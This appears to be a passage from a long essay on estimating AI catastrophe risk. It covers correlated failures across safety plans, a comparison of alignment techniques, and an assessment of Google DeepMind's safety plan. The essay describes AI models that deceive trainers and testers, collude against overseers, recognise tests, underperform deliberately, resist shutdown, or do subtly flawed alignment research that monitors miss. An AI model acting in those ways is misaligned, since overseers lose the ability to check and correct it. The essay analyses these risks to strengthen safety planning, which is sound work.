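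Carlsmith defends the method on the grounds that some arguments require more separate things to be true than others. Anyone estimating the probability that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should multiply the probabilities of those events. He doesn't think he has split his own argument into three premises artificially, because reasonable people can be unsure for separate reasons about whether AI arrives in time, whether alignment is hard, and whether humanity fails. When a single fact would make several premises true, he recommends making that fact a premise. Silver, for example, could have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then estimated Trump's chances both if he was and if he wasn't.

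### The same errors in a safety plan

Carlsmith's appendix also includes versions that list ways to avoid catastrophe, which add up to a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares points out that this doesn't answer his objection, because the 95% is the original 5% subtracted from 100%. Catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so avoiding it requires only one to be false. He suggests listing things that must all be true for humanity to survive.

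In Soares's example, survival needs three conditions: humanity has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and the researchers are competent and take alignment seriously. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse the numbers. He uses them to show that the same modesty makes survival look unlikely when survival is the outcome that needs every condition.

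Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. For instance, a moderately competent research community might solve an easy version of the problem, or people might manage with less than twenty years. In other words, the example treats helpful conditions as necessary, an error Yudkowsky complains about in arguments against catastrophe.

Critics of safety plans can easily make all three errors. If they give each of eight conditions a cautious 70% and multiply, they put the plan's chance of success below 6%. That figure may be too low, because some conditions may have substitutes and others may become much more likely once earlier ones hold. For example, a company that has let evaluators publish embarrassing findings is probably also willing to act on them. Anyone who rejects Carlsmith's 5% because he multiplied too many uncertain steps has the same reason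 to doubt the 6%.

The product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises is a lower limit on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true. For a plan, the product of the conditions' probabilities is an upper limit on the chance that the plan works as written, because a condition missing from the list could still fail. The chance of a good outcome could be higher, since people may improvise or have a backup, so a 43% chance that all eight conditions hold doesn't imply a 57% chance of disaster.

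### Checking the estimate

An analyst can use the same checks on an argument for catastrophe and on a safety plan. One is to estimate directly the chance that at least one condition will fail. A planner who gives each of eight independent conditions 90% should accept a 57% chance of this. If the planner would have said 30%, the estimates are inconsistent. Either the conditions are closely linked, or each should get about 96%, or the planner is too confident in the plan as a whole.

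Subtracting from 100% only reveals inconsistency, so it also helps to follow Soares and separately list the conditions that would all have to hold for the opposite outcome. Suppose an analyst multiplies six 50% chances to show that catastrophe is unlikely, then does the same for survival. Each outcome gets a probability of about 1.6%, which leaves nearly 97% for futures that neither list describes. The analyst has probably treated optional stages as required in both lists.

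The analyst can also check the estimate by regrouping the conditions, either combining those that the same people control or, as Carlsmith advises, separating out a fact that affects many of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the leading governments take the danger seriously. If they do, each of the eight conditions has a 98% chance of holding, and otherwise each has a 58% chance. Every condition still has a 90% chance overall, but if nothing else links them, the chance that all eight hold is about 68% instead of 43%. Regrouping also shows where to concentrate effort. If the governments don't take the danger seriously, the plan has only about a 1% chance of succeeding, so their attitude matters more than any of the eight original conditions.

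A third check is to compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole outcome, preferably written down before the analyst lists any conditions. If the direct estimate is 70% and the product is 43%, either could be wrong. The direct estimate may overlook things that have to go well, and the product may contain any of the errors Yudkowsky describes. The analyst can look for the condition whose probability would have to change to close the gap, and ask whether any evidence supports changing it. Averaging the two estimates would skip this step without finding the error.

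## Backup plans and failures with a shared cause

A backup plan helps only if it can still work despite whatever made the first plan fail. If the diner's car won't start because the night is unusually cold, his neighbour's car may not start either.

### What each extra plan adds

Suppose a government has three plans for avoiding an AI catastrophe, any one of which is enough, and each has a 40% chance of success. If they are independent, all three fail with probability 0.6^3, or about 22%, so there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds. If they always succeed and fail together, the chance is 40%, the same as with a single plan.

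Now suppose all three plans need one shared condition, such as companies being able to tell which models are dangerous, and this condition has a 60% chance of holding. For each plan to have a 40% chance overall, it must succeed two times in three when the condition holds. If nothing else links the plans, all three fail one time in 27 when the condition holds. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.6 × 26/27, or about 58%.

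| Number of plans | Independent | All need one condition with a 60% chance | Succeed and fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 53% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 58% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 59% | 40% |

With the shared condition, no number of plans can raise the total above 60%.

The failure of one plan is also evidence about the others. After the first plan fails, the chance that the shared condition holds drops from 60% to 33%, and the second plan's chance of success drops from 40% to 22%. If the second plan fails too, the third has a less than 10% chance. A different third plan that didn't need the shared condition would add as much with only a 10% chance of success. An estimate of a backup's value should therefore use its chance of working given that the earlier plans have failed.

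Plans that suit opposite circumstances can also be less likely to fail together than plans whose failures are independent. If one plan works only when alignment is easy and another only when it is hard, the second is more likely to succeed in cases where the first fails.

### Separate teams make the same mistakes

Giving the same job to separate teams is a common way to seek independence. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to one another, and a computer runs every version and accepts the majority's answer. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, then ran every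 program on a million random test cases.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, four wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same result as comparing the angles themselves. One of the most plausible explanations Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

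*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Among 48 programs, at least two failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the instructions. The backups still helped, since a single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three that voted failed on 131.

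Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measures how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of using several programs together. Groups of three or five AI-written programs achieved less than half the reliability gain they would have had if their failures were independent, and less than a third when the same model wrote every version.

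These experiments used small programs with known right answers, so the figures don't carry over to strategies for superintelligence. The warning about separate teams still applies, because AI companies hire from the same universities and use similar training methods. It applies even more directly when a company uses one AI model to check another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research finding that models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable. If that continues, a second model will be a weaker check as the first becomes more dangerous.

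### The case for breadth

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens calls a plan "depth-first" if it follows a single path and each step depends on its own condition. He finds eight such conditions in Google's safety plan of April 2025. A "breadth-first" plan consists of several actions taken at once, each chosen to work in a world where the others fail. Having several plans isn't enough to meet this requirement, because they could all be versions of the same idea.

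Dickens also wants breadth within each part of a plan, but he thinks the choice between the main alternatives matters most because it covers the largest share of possible futures. He would like AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require separate plans for different speeds of AI progress. He considers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's plan, which covers four scenarios, the broadest published so far.

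Money and skilled people committed to one plan aren't available for another, so pursuing several plans can lower each one's chance of success. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of success with an organisation's full effort. If the organisation instead splits its effort among three plans, each with a 25% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58% if they are independent, and lower if they share a cause of failure. Splitting is worthwhile if the first share of effort on each plan produces most of the benefit, which is often true of a neglected plan and rarely true of one that can't work with half the effort.

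One plan can also undermine another. If a company races to stay ahead so that it can set safety standards, an international agreement to slow down becomes harder to reach. A commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* therefore looks for low-effort measures that don't interfere with other plans, such as publishing stories in which AI systems behave well, in the hope that later models learn from them. If ten independent measures each had a 5% chance of working, there would be a 40% chance that at least one works. But measures of this kind tend to depend on the same assumption, here that a model's character comes largely from its training text, so ten of them may be little more likely to succeed than one.

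Dickens also recommends looking for the paths that depend on the fewest conditions. In a footnote he concedes that a path should be judged by the probability that all its conditions hold, though he expects paths with fewer conditions to have a better chance in general. Eight independent conditions that are each 98% likely have an 85% chance of all holding, while two that are each 60% likely have only a 36% chance. An analyst can also turn two conditions into six by describing them in more detail, so the number of conditions is a poor way to compare plans.

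### Seven alignment techniques and how they fail

In safety engineering, defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards so that it stays safe even if some fail. AI companies have adopted the idea. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concludes that every current technique for managing AI risk is flawed but that layering them can offer much stronger protection.

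How much backup layers strengthen a strategy depends on whether they fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that has a 1% chance of failure with ten that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, ten times the chance of failure with the single technique.

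Dung and Mai then ask which of seven alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the rating, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.

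The other techniques differ more from ordinary training or act directly on the model's internals. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can handle, developers train a stronger system on the combined results, and the process repeats.

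They rate each technique against seven failure modes:

- **Safety tax:** developers won't or can't accept the cost of the technique, such as a less capable product.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Deception:** early in its development, a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people instead.
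- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition.

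| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
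| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Their main result is that the cheap techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all their failure modes. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have five in common, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share a sixth, collusion. All three adjust a model after it has learned most of its abilities, and all rely on a supervisor that can recognise a good answer. A company that uses all three therefore has far less protection than it would get from three safeguards that fail independently.

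Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these failures, but a Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept these drawbacks while competing with one another, and suggest that publicly funded projects might. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering because, according to the table, bad generalisation is the only failure mode the two definitely share.

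The ratings are the authors' own judgements, which they call highly exploratory and uncertain. They didn't run experiments to see which techniques fail together, but they cite a 2024 experiment that supports their concern. In it, researchers gave a model a hidden trigger that made it misbehave, and three standard training methods used together failed to remove the behaviour.

The paper's text also contradicts its table in three places. In the table, iterated amplification avoids both deception and collusion, but the text says that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two and looks much less attractive as a backup. The table and the detailed discussion both list bad generalisation as a failure mode of representation engineering, because the technique may train a model to deceive more skilfully.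 However, the closing discussion includes bad generalisation among four of debate's failure modes that representation engineering avoids. For Scientist AI, the table marks capability jumps as unclear, but the text calls them a failure mode. Dung and Mai left all three inconsistencies in the version they published in July 2026. None of the three affects the result about the cheap techniques.

A shared "yes" is weaker evidence of correlation than it looks, because it shows that two techniques could fail under the same condition but not how likely that condition is or how often each technique would survive it. The comparison also depends on which failure modes are included. Safety tax, for instance, is a reason nobody would use a technique, whereas the others are reasons it wouldn't work. The seven techniques also can't all be layers in one system, because debate and iterated amplification assume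 that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, while RLHF is applied after the model has learned most of its abilities.

Dung told Foom, a science journalism site, that there had not been much systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI. Foom itself concluded that the companies' techniques don't meet the standard, which goes beyond the paper's evidence. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety tests and regulation, which they expect to be promising additions because they differ so much from training techniques. But these measures share some weaknesses with training techniques, since a model that deceives its trainers would also try to deceive its testers.

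### Four survival stories

The same question arises for humanity's overall prospects of survival. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that each of their four routes to survival over the next few thousand years faces serious obstacles.

A technical plateau would keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, but capabilities have improved steadily with more computing power, and AI systems may soon speed up AI research. Disaster may not require superintelligence, because millions of human-level systems could come to run much of the economy and many weapons. Some critics expect progress to stall for lack of training data or new designs, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems are more likely to delay AI by decades than to stop it for thousands of years.

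A cultural plateau, or ban on the research, is hard to reach because governments don't agree that AI is an existential threat and each fears that its rivals will carry on. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might change this. Their example is the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of passenger airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and are still legal.

To save humanity, alignment only needs to make powerful AI systems indifferent to people, but even indifferent systems would compete with people for resources and might resist human control. Indifference is also unstable, because if a company built a superintelligence that flew off into space and left everyone alone, its engineers would go back to work on a more useful one.

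Oversight requires people to detect and disable dangerous systems, but every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over thousands of years. Even if safety methods usually keep pace with AI, new capabilities will sometimes get ahead of them. Success may also tempt developers to build more powerful systems, until the safeguards no longer work.

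Cappelen and colleagues combine the stories by multiplying their probabilities of failure. Humanity perishes only if four routes to survival fail in turn: a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and effective oversight. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves everyone. Each probability of survival in the table is conditional on the routes to its left having failed.

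| Imaginary estimator | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also consider someone who gives each route a 5% to 25% chance, and put this person's risk of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75^4).

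Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance to bring the risk below 5%. This calculation is a useful test of an optimist's consistency, but the figures in the table are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on how much weight a reader gives the obstacles. Cappelen and colleagues also treat the four stories as a complete list, though they note that an analyst could add a probability for other ways to survive.

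### Are the four routes independent?

Early in the paper, Cappelen and colleagues call the obstacles to the four routes structurally independent. Later they acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. AI systems in conflict with humanity over resources are harder both to align and to control. Fallible people and equipment are also a problem for both routes.

Their formula can handle this, but people who use it may make the mistake that Yudkowsky suspects Silver of making, and estimate how likely oversight is to work in general instead of how likely it is to work if alignment has already failed. If the moderate optimist reconsiders and lowers oversight's chance in that case from 50% to 20%, the risk of destruction rises from about 6% to 10%.

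The speed of AI progress is another shared cause of failure. Slow progress would give governments longer to agree on a ban and researchers longer to work on alignment and oversight. A sudden jump in capabilities would make all three less likely to succeed. Dung and Mai likewise rate most of the techniques they consider as vulnerable to such jumps.

Multiplying failure probabilities also creates the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. If the moderate optimist splits oversight into lie detectors and shutdown switches and gives each a 50% chance of failing, the calculated risk falls from 6.25% to about 3%, though nothing about the world has changed. A shutdown switch is useless if nobody detects the danger, so the two aren't separate routes to survival.

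Success on one route can harm another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one has obvious benefits and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They suggest "accident leveraging", or preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban. Safety work and a ban would then support each other if near misses frightened people enough, though the history of cars gives some reason to doubt that they would.

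### Looking for repeats

Engineers who build critical hardware allow for the possibility that separate components will fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected a component and both of its spares. An analyst can look for similar weaknesses in a strategy by listing the people, measurements, money and beliefs that each plan relies on and checking for anything that appears in more than one plan.

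Suppose a company trains its models to be aligned, monitors them in case the training fails, and supports an international agreement to stop development if both fail. Its lists might look like this:

| | Alignment training | Monitoring | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The company's safety researchers | The same researchers, and security staff | Diplomats and inspectors |
| Measurements | Tests for dangerous capabilities | The same tests, and records of what models do | The same tests, to decide which models to stop |
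| Money | Sales of AI models | Sales of AI models | Government budgets |
| Beliefs | Progress is gradual enough to study each model | Progress is gradual enough for monitors to keep up | Progress is gradual enough for negotiators to finish |

The tests and the belief in gradual progress appear in every column. If the tests have a 70% chance of being good enough and none of the three plans can work without them, the company's chance of success can't exceed 70%. The safety researchers and the sales revenue appear in two columns, so losing either would leave the agreement as the only remaining plan.

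A condition that appears in more than one plan matters only if its failure would break the plans that share it, so the analyst should apply the negation test to each one. For example, the agreement might not need the capability tests if it limited computing power instead. Governments would find that version more restrictive, so it might be less likely to succeed by itself, but it could still be the better backup because it wouldn't depend on the tests.

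Some dependencies appear on the list more than once under different names. "Our evaluations" and "independent assessments" may not be separate measurements, because the outside assessors may use the company's software and see only what the company shows them. The analyst should therefore ask what each item on the list itself relies on. Definitions and documents should get the same check, because the shared weakness in Ron and colleagues' experiment was often a passage in the instructions. If three plans all use one definition of a dangerous model, a mistake in that definition affects them all.

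A premortem can uncover shared causes that the lists miss. The facilitator asks the group to imagine that alignment training has failed and explain why, then asks whether monitoring would still work under each explanation. If most of the explanations involve a model that hides its intentions, monitoring that relies on the model's own account of its reasoning will probably fail for the same reason, but a limit on what the model can access might still work.

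A backup that a company keeps in reserve also depends on someone noticing that the first plan has failed and being willing to switch. Dung and Mai recommend keeping alternative training methods ready in case models start to resist shutdown. But a deceptive model could hide that resistance, and the managers who decide whether to switch may have chosen the original method and promised investors that it worked.

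## Google DeepMind's safety plan and eight conditions it needs

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a long paper on how it intends to build very capable AI without causing a disaster. Michael Dickens considers it the best plan from any leading AI company, and in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* he lists eight conditions that he thinks it depends on. Google DeepMind could reasonably dispute several of them.

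### The plan and its assumptions

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) without severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. Their example of AGI is a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They call their approach a roadmap rather than a solution, because many of the research problems are still open.

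Google DeepMind's safety plan concentrates on misuse, in which a person deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. To prevent misuse, Google tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, Google trains it to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious users, limits who has access, and guards the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) against theft.

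The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to pursue the goals its developers intend. People struggle to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so AI systems would help them do it, for instance through debates between two copies of a model. Shah and colleagues call this amplified oversight. The second, often called AI control, is meant to limit harm if the training fails. The company treats the model like an employee it can't trust, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.

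The plan rests on five assumptions:

- **Current paradigm:** AI will keep improving through more computing power, more data and better algorithms for learning and search.
- **No human ceiling:** progress won't stop when AI matches the most capable people.
- **Uncertain timing:** nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030.
- **Acceleration:** AI that automates research could speed up its own development.
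- **Approximate continuity:** general capabilities won't leap ahead as long as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually.

Google's task would be easier if the three middle assumptions were false and AI stopped at the human level, arrived late or never accelerated. Under the negation test, these assumptions are therefore reasons for taking precautions, much like some of those in Bowman's checklist. The plan does depend on the assumptions that the current paradigm will continue and that progress will be continuous.

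The paradigm assumption could fail in two ways. If progress stalls, the plan becomes largely unnecessary, because the dangers stop growing too. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink their approach fundamentally. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI to need entirely new architectures. This may not contradict the paper, which defines the paradigm so broadly that a new architecture could still fit. But such a broad assumption also offers less protection. For example, a model that reasoned in a form nobody could read would fit the paradigm and still disable one of Google's safeguards.

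### What has changed since April 2025

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still call the paper the best place to read their team's overall vision, but the team's priorities have changed. The team used to avoid working on the current versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because they seemed like poor analogies for future systems. It now thinks that methods for aligning them have a good chance of carrying over to the systems that will speed up AI research. It has also moved most of its interpretability work away from sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding concepts inside a model, after mostly negative results.

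Google's tests for dangerous capabilities follow a separate document, Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, which it has revised twice since the paper, in September 2025 and April 2026. Dickens wrote his article shortly after April 2025 and published it in June 2026, noting that he wasn't sure about the current state of companies' plans. His conditions still apply to the overall vision, but the newer documents change the evidence for several of them.

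### Two different outcomes

Dickens is looking for a path to aligned superintelligence, but Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence to future research. They expect that if anyone ever builds it, AI systems will already have made human researchers obsolete, and each generation of aligned AI will help to align the next. They call this bootstrapping. They contrast their approach with the one OpenAI described in 2022, which focused on automating alignment research. Google DeepMind treats automation as a way to speed up the research, not as the main aim.

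Dickens writes that the plan "requires using AI to bootstrap AI alignment". That is true for superintelligence but overstated for the paper's narrower goal, AGI without severe harm. Four of his eight conditions concern the helper AI that would do the bootstrapping, and the narrower goal requires them only if AI progress gets too fast for human safety researchers to keep up.

### Predictable progress

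Dickens's first condition is that capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps. If one new model could suddenly do every job in the economy, Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem, so the plan would fail. But they can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. If a model suddenly became excellent at one narrow task, its weakness at others would probably still prevent it from carrying out a complicated attack. The plan therefore requires that no jump be both large and general, while finer predictability is helpful but not necessary.

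The paper's evidence for continuity is decent. When researchers predicted scores on broad benchmarks for models trained with ten times as much computing power, they were off by at most about 20 percentage points. Sudden gains occur on single tasks, but the paper identifies only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and the two it describes each took roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more. Some jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady improvement look sudden. The paper acknowledges that this explanation is only partly reassuring, since a model often becomes useful or dangerous only when it gets the whole answer right.

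More recent evidence also suggests that general ability is improving fairly smoothly. Shah and Farquhar's team helped the research organisation Epoch AI develop a method for combining many benchmarks into one measure, partly to detect acceleration. The best model's score on Epoch's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, close to the average rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Scores on individual tests have risen far less smoothly. On ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September.

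Shah and colleagues set aside goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns during use, partly because models learned new concepts poorly. They cited an earlier ARC-AGI test as a measure of that skill. The rise in scores weakens the case for leaving the problem until later, though it doesn't show that models' goals are drifting.

The most likely failure is a sudden increase in the computing power, data or research effort that goes into a model. The continuity assumption covers only gradual increases in these inputs, and companies decide how gradual they are. A commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* points out that Anthropic's models rise steadily on Epoch's index except for Mythos, which was also much larger than its predecessors. Mythos is consistent with continuity as Shah and colleagues define it, but it could still have surprised a safety team that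 was predicting capabilities from the date alone.

Researchers may also find jumps in capability harder to see. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, says its tasks no longer measure the newest models well. If a test is too easy for a model, the model could improve a great deal without scoring much higher.

### Time to respond

The next condition is that Google will have enough time to develop safeguards once stronger capabilities appear. Continuous progress doesn't guarantee this, because progress can be smooth relative to research effort and still be very fast in calendar time if AI systems do the research.

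Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model to show how. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Then:

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and β measures how much harder progress gets as researchers use up the easier ideas. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if λ is greater than β, and more time if λ is smaller. The best data come from computer chess, where one study estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In the other fields it examined, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overstates growth because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and understates it because it holds the number of computers fixed. It shows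 that runaway progress is possible, but not that it is likely.

The paper proposes to handle acceleration by automating safety research as well. It predicts that, in the near term, AI will speed up safety and capabilities research at similar rates, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and creating datasets. But the time available for safety work would then depend on the helper AI, so if that AI failed, the plan would also lose its remedy for fast progress.

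Google can also gain time by waiting. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. Google wanted stronger defences against misuse and against malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads. It also wanted to improve its monitoring for misalignment and the sandboxes that isolate the model from other systems. This is good evidence that the company will delay a release, though it also shows that the model was ready before the safeguards were.

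A company can still use a model internally when it limits the public release. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, Google's internal teams, like the trusted outside defenders, would get Argon without its restrictions on cybersecurity work. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company too, so the most likely failure is that Google relies on a model internally before putting adequate safeguards in place.

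Shane Legg, a Google DeepMind co-founder and one of the paper's authors, seems to share some of the worry. He warned in September 2026 that capabilities must not outpace safety controls, and called Amodei's proposal to slow down "worth considering", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Time to respond helps only if Google is prepared to pause both release and internal use for as long as its safeguards need. If it isn't, the condition is necessary.

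### Knowing which capabilities are dangerous

Google adds its strictest safeguards when a model reaches a critical capability level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets these levels by tracing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. According to Dickens, the plan needs Google or someone else to judge accurately which level is dangerous.

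The plan can work even if Google sets some levels too low, because that wastes money and frustrates customers but doesn't hurt anyone. If it sets a level too high, it releases a dangerous model without the necessary protection. So the plan requires only that the levels aren't too high.

Even that is hard to establish. For cyberattacks, the critical level is the point at which a model gives attackers enough help to increase expected harm "at severe scale". That definition names a harm, but testers still have to decide what score on what test corresponds to it. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. One of its levels for AI research is even harder to use as a warning, because a model reaches it when it "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, so Google can confirm it only after the acceleration has happened.

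Google sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to get earlier warning. When a model reaches one, Google assesses it more closely and may then add safeguards, or move the threshold if it judges the model still far from the critical level. The April 2026 version also added less severe levels, including one for models that might be able to get around basic oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the new version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

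Google has already had to apply these distinctions to Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached several thresholds. A careful company can handle this uncertainty by acting as if the model had reached them. It would be worse if harm came about in a way nobody foresaw, because Google would have no threshold for it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a dangerous capability that emerges from several components working together, each of which an attacker could easily copy. Safeguards on any single component would then achieve little.

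### Tests that reveal the danger

The misuse half of the plan works only if the tests don't underestimate the model. Google adds safeguards against misuse only after its tests find a dangerous capability, so if they miss one, the plan as written fails, even if the threshold is well chosen.

For AI research, Google can fall back on measuring how much its models are speeding up its own work, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into using them for this research than it does itself. It has no equivalent fallback for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where an attacker might try much harder than its testers.

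The fault tree for undetected capabilities included testers failing to get a model to do its best, which is probably the most likely failure at present. For example, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation scored it at 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with standard software around the model, and at 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. A tester with only the first result would have badly underestimated what users could do with the model. Google tries to allow for this by giving models extra tools and computing power in tests, and by leaving a margin below each critical level.

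Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Argon does so much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always try to look safe. Shah and Farquhar describe alignment tests in which Gemini behaved worse when it realised it was being tested, because it thought the researchers were testing its strategic skill. That error at least makes developers more cautious, but a test that can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is provides poor evidence for releasing it.

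Their team has built more realistic tests from situations that models met in actual use. They give a model a chance to sabotage something and see whether it does. They think these tests could catch early schemers (models that secretly work against their developers), but probably not very competent ones. They write that a test that reliably caught a deceptive model would be hugely important, but building one seems intractable.

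### A helper that people can trust or check

The remaining four conditions concern the AI that would help with alignment research. For the first, Dickens says developers must align the helper, be able to spot its misalignment easily enough, or be able to supervise it so well that its alignment doesn't matter. The plan needs at least one of these for bootstrapping, but each one individually is helpful rather than necessary.

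The three routes are not fully separate. Shah and colleagues write that only their first line of defence, an aligned model, makes bootstrapping possible. An aligned helper would try its best to align the next model. AI control can stop a misaligned helper from causing severe harm, but it can't make the helper do good research, and people may not notice if the research is bad. For example, the helper could leave out an important objection without breaking any rule that a monitor enforces.

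This is the central dispute over using AI for alignment research. Supporters can argue that human researchers will be too slow once AI accelerates capabilities research, and that much safety work is easy to check. If a helper designs a monitor, for example, a red team can attack the safeguards and count how many attacks the monitor catches. Critics can reply that the hardest questions have no such test. If a helper argues that a superintelligence will remain loyal after it becomes too powerful to control, nobody can safely test that claim. The most likely failure is therefore that helpers produce flawed research on questions where people can't tell that it's wrong.

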